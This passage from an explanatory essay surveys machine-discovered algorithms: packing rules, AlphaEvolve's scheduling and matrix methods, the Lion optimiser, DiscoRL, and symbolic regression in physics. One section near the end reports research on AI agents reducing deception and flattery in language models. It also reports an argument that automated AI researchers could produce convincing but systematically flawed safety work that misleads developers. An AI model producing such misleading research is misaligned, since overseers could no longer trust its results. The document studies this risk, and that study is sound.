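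Herrmann and Pallez confirmed this for c12 and c14. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on their graph. A two-threshold rule with fixed thresholds is specialised too. In the worst case it can use c / (c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the bin capacity. With c = 100 and b = 21, that is 27% too many. For a new distribution, one can either run FunSearch again or retune a and b. Retuning takes far less work, and it is possible because the idea behind the rule is readable. Users who understand that idea can also expect trouble when there are few items or many small ones.

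The choice of score can cause a similar weakness. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a batch on a graphics processor with limited capacity. They trained the rules on two days of records from Microsoft's Azure service and tested them on five later days. Rules scored by their average result admitted 29.8% more value than first come, first served. But they did worse than first come, first served on 7.5% of the request streams, mostly because they turned away low-value requests to wait for better ones and the stream ended before any came. BestFit beats c12 on short lists of items for much the same reason.

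Karimi and colleagues then changed the score. For each stream, they subtracted the first-come, first-served result from the new rule's result, then scored the rule by the average of the worst 5% of these differences. The resulting rules did worse than first come, first served on fewer than 0.01% of the streams, but their average gain fell to 12.3%. On two other problems, however, the new score produced rules with better averages as well.

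Because the rules were code, Karimi and colleagues could see what had changed and, unlike with c14, connect lines of code with the behaviour they caused. The earlier rules estimated how many requests were still to come and kept space for them, while the new ones limited how many requests they turned away. The new mechanism resembled one in an existing human-designed rule. In the test, that existing rule never did worse than first come, first served and gained 6.2% on average.

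### The rule in Google's data centres

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch improved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Users can also have it optimise several scores at once, which can include a language model's grade of each program's simplicity, so that the search favours readable programs.

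Google used AlphaEvolve on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Assigning jobs is a kind of bin packing, in which a machine that has run out of memory but still has free processors is like a bin with a gap that nothing fits. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the rule AlphaEvolve found as a simple function that rates how suitable each machine is for a job. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

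Google could also have used a scheduler trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the results of its own decisions. Novikov and colleagues report that the company preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. By their account, Google did not have to give up performance to get an interpretable rule.

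Other work on scheduling makes the practical reasons plausible. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports that ordinary rules beat a reinforcement learning scheduler on some individual cases, and that engineers had no easy way to adjust the network for those cases. It proposes training a readable scheduler to imitate the network's good decisions. When a short function performs poorly on a case, an engineer can at least change a line and run it again.

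But both the 0.7% figure and the judgement that the rule is interpretable come from its developer, Google. Zhao, Wen and colleagues, who built a competing system, complain in *ResearchEVO* (2026) that AlphaEvolve and other program-search systems return only code, with no explanation of why it works. Both claims can be true if Google means only that engineers can follow the function, which is mainly what they need when fixing a fault. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the best-performing algorithm may not be the easiest to explain, so their system searches for performance first and writes an explanation afterwards.

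### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

A packing rule can always turn out slightly worse than expected on new items. Matrix multiplication methods don't have this uncertainty, because each is either correct for all matrices or incorrect. For correct methods, accuracy means using as few multiplications as possible.

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two tables with two rows and two columns, the usual method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Suppose the first matrix has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, and the second has e and f above g and h. Strassen's method calculates seven products:

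- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four entries of the answer are sums of these products:

- top left = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- top right = m₃ + m₅
- bottom left = m₂ + m₄
- bottom right = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Anyone can check the top right entry, a(f − h) + (a + b)h, which simplifies to af + bh, as in the usual method.

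Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the letters can stand for matrices as well as numbers. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block multiplications of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total, compared with 64 for the usual method. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying the method at ten successive levels reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

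All methods of this kind have the same form. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. The whole method is thus a list of weights. If u, v and w are the weights for the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer, the method is correct if

Σᵣ uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wᵣₖ = tᵢⱼₖ

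for every combination of i, j and k. The sum runs over the products r. The target tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call the full set of targets a tensor and the list of weights a decomposition of it.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such weights into a single-player game. In each move, their system AlphaTensor chooses the weights for one product and subtracts that product's contribution from the targets. It wins when nothing is left, and fewer moves are better. For 4 × 4 matrices it found a method with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic limited to 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

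For ordinary numbers, 49 multiplications remained the record for 56 years among methods that also work on blocks, and so can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other methods need fewer than 49 but can't be used this way. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that can, which uses complex numbers and needs 48 multiplications. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it needs about 255 million multiplications, roughly 10% fewer than Strassen's method.

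The method with 48 products has 16 weights of each of three kinds per product, or 2,304 in all. To check it, a computer calculates 4,096 sums and compares each with its target. AlphaEvolve's evaluator first rounds the weights to whole or half numbers, so the comparison is exact. The check takes almost no time, and a person can accept the result without trusting AlphaEvolve, much as with the computer-checked proofs in a later section.

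The check does not explain why 48 products are enough. Each of the 4,096 sums comes out right because many terms cancel, and no single term has a meaning of its own, unlike the points for missed payments in a credit score. The check also does not show whether 47 products would work for complex numbers too. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known method takes 23 multiplications, mathematicians do not know the minimum.

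People have nevertheless improved the method without a full explanation of it. The original version multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so it saves nothing for real matrices. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used the symmetries of the problem to turn it into a version with 48 multiplications and only rational weights, which needs no complex multiplications for real matrices.

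AlphaEvolve produced the 2,304 weights indirectly, by rewriting a program that starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until they fit the targets. Over 15 rounds of changes, it added random noise to help the search explore, a penalty for weights that are not close to whole or half numbers, and a step that occasionally replaces weights at random. Engineers can read this program to see what each change is for and how the search found the weights, but they cannot learn from it why so few products suffice.

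*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) has a language model write three separate functions: one to create a starting arrangement, one to improve it and one to disturb it. In the researchers' judgement, these programs are easier for people to interpret and debug than a single large one. The restriction did not reduce performance on the packing problem they tested, which asks for the smallest hexagon that can hold a given number of hexagons with sides of length 1. For 11 hexagons, the best human arrangement needed a hexagon with sides of 3.9434, and AlphaEvolve's needed 3.9301. Conventional optimisation software reached 3.9249 without a language model, and *ImprovEvolve* reached 3.9245.

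Their program also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without further changes. A comparable system had written a program in one piece for 11 hexagons, but when they tried it on 12, the hexagons overlapped. An expert then made three small edits to their program, such as switching to a standard optimisation routine better suited to the constraints, and the edited version found record packings for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons.

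## Learning algorithms discovered as formulas and as neural networks

Google researchers have also used program search to find learning algorithms, the rules by which other models learn. A learning rule can be written as code or stored in a neural network's weights, so researchers have looked for rules in both forms, though only the code is readable.

Training a neural network means changing its weights in many small steps. Each step begins by calculating a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. AdamW, long the standard choice for large models, stores running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. An optimiser's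 accuracy is how well the models it trains perform.

### Lion, an optimiser found as a program

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a better optimiser by evolving short programs. They started with a population of 1,000 programs, all copies of AdamW. The search repeatedly picked two programs, copied the better one, inserted, deleted or altered one line of the copy at random, and dropped the oldest program. It scored each program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on a TPU, a chip that Google makes for machine learning. Starting from AdamW mattered, because the best of two million programs written at random was still clearly worse than AdamW. The search took about 3,000 days of TPU time.

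Some programs did well only on the small models used for scoring. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the promising ones on a task 10 times larger, then tried those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times larger.

By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines had no effect on a program's output. A computer deleted these lines from the winning program automatically, which left 12. People did most of the remaining work:

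- They removed two functions, clip and arcsin, because the results were just as good without them.
- They removed a third function, cosh, because the next training step overwrote its result.
- They noticed that three lines, which squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, did nothing but extract its sign.
- They merged two running averages into one.

The merger takes a line of algebra. Let g be the gradient and v the stored average. With rounded constants, the program calculated m = 0.1g + 0.9v and then replaced v with −0.1g + 1.1m, which equals 0.01g + 0.99v. The program's actual constants were 0.899 and 1.109, which put a weight of 0.997 on the old average instead of 0.99. The published optimiser, Lion, is therefore a tidied relative of the winning program and not an exact copy. Its update is

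c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η( sign(c) + λw )

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here w is the weight, m is the stored average, η is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the weight is pulled towards zero, as in AdamW. In an example with invented numbers, two weights each equal 0.5 and each have a stored average of 0.02, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

| Gradient g | c | sign(c) | New weight | New average m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
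| 0.10 | 0.028 | +1 | 0.49895 | 0.0208 |
| −0.30 | −0.012 | −1 | 0.50095 | 0.0168 |

One gradient is three times the size of the other, but both weights move by 0.001, apart from the small pull towards zero. In the second row, the new gradient outweighs the average and reverses the direction of the step, but the stored average stays positive. If the next gradient is zero, the weight will move down again. A new gradient can therefore change Lion's next step without cancelling the older gradients in the stored average. Using 0.99 in both places would have left the direction of the step unchanged, and using 0.9 in both would have made the stored average negative. When Chen and colleagues tested such versions on a small image model, accuracy fell from 79.5% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

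A larger image model reached 77.4% accuracy with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. The gain shrank to 0.65 points when the researchers trained the model on heavily altered copies of the pictures, a common way to prevent overfitting. Large language models predicted text equally well with either algorithm. Lion stores one number per weight instead of two, so one model that needed 16 chips with AdamW needed 8 with Lion. Lion is also short enough to work through by hand.

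### How well people understand Lion

Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise to the updates, and that this noise reduces overfitting. As evidence, they point to an image model that made more errors on its training pictures with Lion than with AdamW, but fewer on new ones. This result fits their explanation, but it would also fit any other explanation in which Lion reduces overfitting.

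The formula shows that if λw is larger than 1 in size, the pull towards zero is stronger than the sign term, so the weight moves towards zero whatever the gradient is. With λ = 0.1, training therefore pushes any weight outside the range from −10 to 10 back towards it. The formula also has a weakness, because a weight close to its best value still moves by the full step, however small its gradient, and so can jump back and forth. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the abruptness of the sign function can cause convergence problems in some models, and describes a successor, RLion, that uses a smooth arctangent curve instead.

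According to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), Lion has performed better than or comparably to its rivals on several large vision, language and image-generation tasks. This agrees with the mixed results in the original paper, but the survey summarises published work and is not a new benchmark.

### A reinforcement learning rule stored in a network

In 2022 Luke Metz and colleagues at Google introduced VeLO, an optimiser in the form of a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs changes to the weights. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, cite it as an example of work that can take thousands of TPU-months, compared with about 100 for Lion. Chen and colleagues argued that such black-box optimisers struggle with models much larger than those they were trained on. But the nine other optimisers they compared with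 Lion on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, were all formulas rather than neural networks.

The strongest results for a network come from reinforcement learning. The learner, called an agent, receives rewards for its actions, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most algorithms also have the agent predict future reward. In DQN, a well-known algorithm designed by people, the target for a prediction is easy to understand because it is the reward just received plus a discounted prediction for the next situation. If the reward is 1, the prediction for the next situation is 5 and the discount is 0.99, the target is 5.95.

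Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind let a network, which they call the meta-network, produce the targets. The agent puts out its policy, a conventional estimate of future reward and two lists of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. One list depends on what the agent observes and the other also depends on the action. The meta-network takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It processes the stretch backwards in time and puts out targets for the policy and the two lists. The agent then changes its weights to reduce

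D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + auxiliary terms,

where π is the policy, y and z are the two lists, hats mark the targets, and D measures how far an output is from its target.

The meta-network starts out random, so at first its targets are useless. Oh and colleagues improved it by having many agents learn from it in different games. If η now stands for the meta-network's weights, θ for an agent's weights and J for the agent's total reward, the direction of improvement is approximately the average of

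(∇η θ)(∇θ J).

The first factor is how much a small change in the rule would have changed the agent, and the second is how much that change would affect the agent's reward. If raising one weight of the meta-network by 0.01 raises one agent weight by 0.02, and each unit of that agent weight adds 3 points to the reward, the reward rises by 0.06. The computer calculates this for all the weights at once, so it can use every round of play to adjust the entire rule.

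Oh and colleagues trained two rules, Disco57 on 57 Atari video games and Disco103 on those games plus two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives their main results:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 128 agents, 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 206 agents, 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86, above all published rules designed by people | Similar to Disco57 |
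| ProcGen | Above published methods, without training on it | Higher than Disco57, after training on it |
| Crafter, new to both | Competitive | Human level |

The Atari figure is the average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 NetHack contest, without extra rewards or subtasks designed for that game.

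The rule's advantage depends on the setting. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used Disco103 to train five small agents on each of six tasks. The agents received short lists of numbers instead of images and had 4 million steps to learn, far fewer than in the original Atari tests. Disco103 beat DQN on two tasks and lost on four, including Breakout, where it averaged 1.55 points and DQN averaged 9.18. Disco103 was trained for very different conditions, so the result does not contradict its Atari record. But one cannot assume that the machine-found rule will be more accurate on a small problem.

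### What the network's predictions mean

Oh and colleagues examined Disco57 after training to learn what its two unlabelled lists of predictions had come to represent. The predictions often spiked shortly before important events such as large rewards. They also carried information about how evenly the agent would later spread its probabilities over the possible actions, and they depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the reward estimate did. When the researchers disturbed the predictions for later moments, the targets for the present changed considerably. The discovered rule therefore uses bootstrapping, as DQN does, meaning that it corrects earlier predictions using later ones.

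This improves our understanding, but mostly of what the predictions are associated with. A person could not use it to calculate the next target or to know in advance which games the rule will fail on.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) calls the update machinery of Disco103 an "uninspected black box" and tests one part of it, a memory that persists between updates. Luo multiplied all the rewards in a simple game called Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Agents trained with Disco103 played well at every scale, but when Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, they played well only at factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps Disco103 work with very small rewards.

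Luo also found that Disco103 appeared to adapt much better than DQN when the game's controls were swapped midway. But the DQN agent had been storing more old experience, and with equal storage it did slightly better than Disco103. Luo found this out by experiment, much as Herrmann and Pallez worked out what c14 does. These were small games, though, and in all 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari game Pong, the agents kept losing almost every point.

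### Replacing a network with a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues trained a network and then wrote a formula to take its place. They began with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. PPO increases rA, minus a penalty for changing the policy too much:

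max( 0, (r − clip(r)) × A ).

Here clip(r) is r limited to a range, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. Lu and colleagues replaced the penalty with a small network whose initial output was close to PPO's penalty, and trained it to maximise the final reward. According to *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), they multiplied every input to the network by 1 − r or log r and left out constant terms, so the penalty is zero when the policy does not change. Together with similar conditions, this guarantees in theory that learning converges.

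Lu and colleagues gave the network only r and A. It could also have used other information, such as how far training had progressed, but they wanted to be able to analyse the result and compare it with PPO. After studying the network's output, they wrote the penalty as

max( 0, x − k tanh(x/k) ),

with x = (r − 1)A and k = 2 for good actions (A ≥ 0), and x = A log r and k = 0.6 for bad ones. Two cases show how it differs from PPO:

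| Case | PPO's penalty | Penalty from the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Good action (A = 1) becomes 50% more likely | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Bad action (A = −1) becomes half as likely | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The new rule lets the agent favour successful actions much more strongly than PPO does, but keeps it fairly cautious about giving up unsuccessful ones. This would be hard to notice from a network's weights.

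Lu and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for both the network and the formula on simulated robots, and both transferred to new settings. Replacing the network with the formula therefore seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all. Any loss is more likely to have happened earlier, when they limited the network to two quantities so that people could understand it.

### The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison

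Lion and DiscoRL do different jobs, so comparing their results cannot show whether formulas or networks make better learning rules. Goldie and colleagues compared both forms on the same jobs. They trained networks, used symbolic regression to search for formulas that imitated the networks, and separately had a language model write rules as code, starting from a good human-designed algorithm.

| Rule to be learned | On the training tasks | On new tasks |
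|---|---|---|
| Penalty like the one above | Network and formula similar, code worse | Code best |
| Optimiser with few inputs | Code best | Code best |
| Optimiser with many inputs, no memory | Network far ahead | Network far ahead |
| Optimiser with many inputs and a memory | Network did well but overfitted | Code best |

Readable rules did well when there were few inputs. With many inputs, the formula search settled on rules that were almost constant, and the language model could not use the extra information well. The code that did best in the last row was very similar to Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, and had a step size tuned separately for each task. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt a formula for networks with a memory. One such rule has 19 inputs, so a formula covering 20 steps would have needed more than 380 variables. DiscoRL's meta-network would be even harder to express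 as a formula because it uses hundreds of predictions per step.

Goldie and colleagues also rated each kind of rule for interpretability. They rated networks lowest, formulas in the middle because they contained many unexplained constants, and the language model's code highest because the model explained its proposals in words. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a model's explanation of its code can be wrong, as with the packing rules. The researchers trained each rule only once. Their language model was o3-mini, from early 2025, so newer models might handle many inputs better. They also left out a direct search for formulas, like the one that found Lion, because testing thousands of programs in reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation.

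### Whether the form or the search explains the result

DiscoRL's results suggest that the amount and variety of training matter a great deal. Disco103 has the same form as Disco57 but was trained on more kinds of game, and it did better on almost everything. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already trained a network to learn both what to predict and how to learn from it, but it used much simpler tasks, such as small grid worlds, and its rule did not perform as well as the later ones.

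Gaspard's experiment supports the same conclusion. He trained a meta-network from scratch with DiscoRL's procedure, but on 16 randomly generated games and for about 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. On all six tasks designed by people, the resulting rule did better than an untrained one but worse than DQN. Storing a rule in a network is evidently not enough to make it good. The games and agents also differed from DeepMind's, so the shorter training may not be the only cause of the weak results.

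But the form affects what a search can achieve. In a commentary for *Nature*, Lehman (2025) wrote that the main conceptual advance was a new space of possible rules, broad enough to include good new ones but smooth enough to search. Smoothness matters because a computer can improve a network by adjusting its weights slightly, whereas changing one line of a program may break it. Testing a program yields only a score, while testing a network also shows how to change every weight. The two searches did not use hugely different amounts of computing, with about 5,100 core-days for Disco103 and about 3,000 days on an older type of TPU for Lion.

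The network probably performed better in reinforcement learning because it can use many inputs and because gradients make it practical to search a very large space of rules. No study has compared a formula and a network using the same inputs, tasks and amount of computation at DiscoRL's scale, so it is unknown how close a readable rule could come to the network's performance.

### Training methods invented by language-model agents

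Language models can also search a large space while keeping the result in code. One such search produced VAD-CFR, an algorithm for learning to play games that outperformed strong existing methods. Its discoverers describe its mechanisms as non-intuitive, which suggests that, as with c14, people can read the code without easily seeing why it works.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gave language-model agents the broader task of proposing training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving its general ability. The best methods clearly reduced the behaviour they targeted, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best agents did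 better than 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the people could not improve their methods after seeing the scores. The paper's main results are about behaviour and general ability, not whether people could follow the methods or explain why they worked. People can presumably read a training recipe and the examples it uses, but they would not learn from this how the training changes a model with billions of weights. The tests on larger models and new conversations are good evidence that the methods work beyond the original benchmarks, but they don't explain why the methods work.

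*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this gap could be dangerous in research tasks that have no clear measure of success. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers could then wrongly conclude that a model is safe. The Anthropic study avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure. Without such a benchmark, people would have to judge a method by its reasoning, so they would need to understand why it is supposed to work.

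## Formulas and instrument designs in physics

Physicists found formulas in tables of measurements long before they had computers. Johannes Kepler studied thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations and found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, a law that later helped Isaac Newton develop his theory of gravity. Symbolic regression uses a computer to do what Kepler did by hand, searching for a short formula that fits the data.

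### How a program searches for a formula

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that searches for formulas that fit data. PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for m / (r × r) has a division at the top, with branches to m and to a multiplication, which in turn branches to r and r. By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by the number of nodes in its tree, which is five here. Users can change how much each node counts, since a function that is unfamiliar to one physicist may be routine for another.

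The search resembles the one that found Lion. PySR starts with random formulas of three nodes, such as 3.2 + x, by default 1,000 in each of 40 populations. It then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a few formulas at random from a population and usually picks the fittest.
2. It changes a copy of that formula, for example by turning a multiplication into an addition, or exchanges branches between two formulas.
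3. It puts the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population.
4. After many such changes, it simplifies the formulas by algebra and tunes their constants to fit the data.
5. It copies some good formulas from one population to another.

Simplification has to wait because some useful formulas are reached by changing useless ones. The expression x × x − x × x is always zero, but replacing one x with y turns it into x × x − x × y.

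PySR also penalises any level of complexity that has become common in a population, so the search keeps working on both short and long formulas. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, and someone has to choose among them. Cranmer argues that the most insightful equation is often one that balances accuracy with simplicity, and that scientists who want only accuracy could use other kinds of machine learning.

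### Choosing from the list

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, give such a list for an imaginary world in which the pull between two bodies halves when their distance doubles, whereas real gravity falls to a quarter. They simulated bodies moving in a plane, trained a neural network to predict the motion, and used an older program, Eureqa, to find a formula for the signal that the network passed from one body to another. In the table, m is the mass of the body that exerts the pull, r is the distance, and Δx and Δy are the distance's horizontal and vertical parts. The table omits the shortest formulas, which fit worst.

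| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6mΔx / r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6mΔx) / r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59mΔy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55mΔy − 15.5mΔx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 20 | (4.58mΔy − Δx − 15.2mΔx) / r² − 0.227 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 22 | (4.53mΔy − 1.53Δx − 15.0mΔx) / r² − 0.209 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

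The score measures how sharply the error fell compared with the next simpler formula:

score = [ ln(error of the simpler formula) − ln(error) ] / added complexity.

Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula at complexity 16 because it has the largest drop in log error per unit of added complexity in the list, (ln 2.48 − ln 0.466) / 2 = 0.84. Adding more terms hardly reduces the error.

The chosen formula has the form of the true law. Dividing Δx and Δy by r gives the direction of the pull, and dividing by r again makes the pull weaken with distance. The numbers 4.59 and −15.5 differ because the network's signal mixes the two directions. The most accurate formula, of complexity 22, has a 19% lower error but gets the physics slightly wrong, because it contains a Δx term without the mass, which the true force does not have. The extra term probably describes a quirk of the network.

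### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem whose answer nobody knew. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. They wanted to predict the overdensity δ at each halo, which is 0 where matter has its average density and 1 where it is twice as dense. Their data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. They proceeded as follows:

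1. They linked every pair of halos less than about 150 million light years apart.
2. They trained a graph network, which consists here of two smaller networks. The first takes two linked halos and produces a "message" of 100 numbers. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a halo, and the second network uses the total and the halo's own properties to predict δ.
3. During training, they penalised large messages. This pushed 99 of the 100 numbers practically to zero.
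4. They used Eureqa to find one formula for the first network and another for the second.
5. They joined the two formulas and fitted the constants to the simulation again.

Splitting the problem into parts makes the search feasible. If each of two parts needs a billion trial formulas, searching for them separately takes two billion trials, while searching for their combination takes a billion times a billion. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on simulated particles, without a neural network, it returned formulas that fitted badly and meant nothing. The network, although a black box, was therefore needed to find a readable formula.

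With M for the halo's own mass, and Mⱼ and dⱼ for the mass and distance of a neighbour, the formula is

δ ≈ C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇).

The sum runs over the neighbours, and the seven constants C come from the data. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand and 0.421 for predicting the same δ for every halo. Another extracted formula replaced the halos' masses, which astronomers cannot observe as directly, with their speeds. Its error was 0.120, about the same as that of the hand-designed formula.

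The constant C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's influence stops almost abruptly at a certain distance. A neighbour 10% closer than the distance at which its weight falls to half counts for 89% of its full weight, and one 10% farther away counts for 13%. In effect, the formula adds up the mass within a fixed radius, much as the hand-made one does. But it divides the total by a term that grows with the halo's own mass, whereas the hand-made formula multiplies by such a term. Cranmer and colleagues say the formula makes physical sense because near and heavy neighbours count for more. They left the remaining differences for later study, so part of the formula is unexplained even though people can read all of it.

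Penalising the messages restricts the network to make it more readable, and it reduced accuracy only a little. Cranmer and colleagues compared penalised and unrestricted networks on twelve simulated systems of particles. The penalised network had the lower error on new data in eight systems and the higher error in three, with one tie. They also tried to recover the force law in eight of the systems, and succeeded in six with the penalised networks but in none with the unrestricted ones. A different penalty, which added randomness to the messages, made predictions worse in all twelve systems, so the effect on accuracy depends heavily on the restriction.

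### Halos unlike the training data

In a further test, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of the halos, those with δ above 1, and trained a new network on the rest. The formula they extracted from this network had the same form as before.

| | Average error on the training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

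The network's error was 22% lower than the formula's on the training halos, but the formula's error was 37% lower than the network's on the densest halos.

The first column may overstate the network's accuracy, because the network has far more parameters to fit to those halos. The second column is stronger evidence, but it comes from one simulation and one way of removing data. *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model* (2023) applies symbolic regression outside simulations, to rogue waves, which are far higher than the waves around them.

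### Why a short formula can do better outside its range

Kepler's law shows how restricting a model's form can improve its predictions. Suppose we know the distances and periods of the planets only as far as Jupiter, which orbits at 5.2 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and takes 11.9 years. A flexible model might join the data points with straight lines and extend the last line, from Mars to Jupiter, outwards. For Saturn, at 9.54 times the Earth's distance, it predicts a period of 23.6 years. Kepler's law gives 9.54^1.5, or 29.5 years, which is correct.

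Cranmer and colleagues point out that many neural networks are made of linear pieces because of the type of unit they use, so they continue in a straight line beyond their data. If such a network were fitted to the planets out to Jupiter, more planets inside Jupiter's orbit would improve the fit there, but predictions beyond it would still follow a straight line.

A short formula can still predict badly outside the data. An exponential curve through Mars and Jupiter is as short as Kepler's law, but it gives Saturn a period of about 104 years, far worse than the straight line's estimate. Restricting a search to short formulas improves predictions outside the data only if the true relation is short and the search finds it or something close to it. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that simple models generalise better because they discourage overfitting and isolate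 the main mechanism of a system, and they would accept some loss of accuracy to get such a model. The failure of the exponential curve is a reason to test the mechanism before relying on it.

Noise was probably the main reason simple rules matched complex models in predicting rearrest. A simulation of gravity has little noise, and a short formula does well there because the force behind the data is simple.

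People can also see from a formula where it will be unreliable. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of Newton's law of gravity, which has the distance in its denominator and so goes wrong as the distance approaches zero. It is much harder to tell where a neural network will go wrong without testing it under those conditions.

### Detector designs that physicists explained afterwards

A computer search for gravitational-wave detector designs did better because it did not use human ideas. The American observatory LIGO splits a laser beam and sends it down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm while shortening the other, which changes the light where the beams meet again.

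Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better detector layouts. Just ten optical parts can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, too many to try one by one, so they began with a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it. The computer can gradually turn one layout into another by adjusting up to 463 numbers in the largest grid, so it can search in small steps, as in the training of a neural network.

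A standard simulator calculated the sensitivity of each design at 100 frequencies. Krenn and colleagues kept the parts within realistic limits and penalised designs that put too much light through any of them. Another routine simplified the designs by deleting parts that had no effect on sensitivity. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

They compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, and optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target to make the comparison fair. About 50 of the new designs did better than Voyager. The grid can represent Voyager too, so a complete search would have done at least as well.

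| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over the optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use, such as black-hole mergers | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
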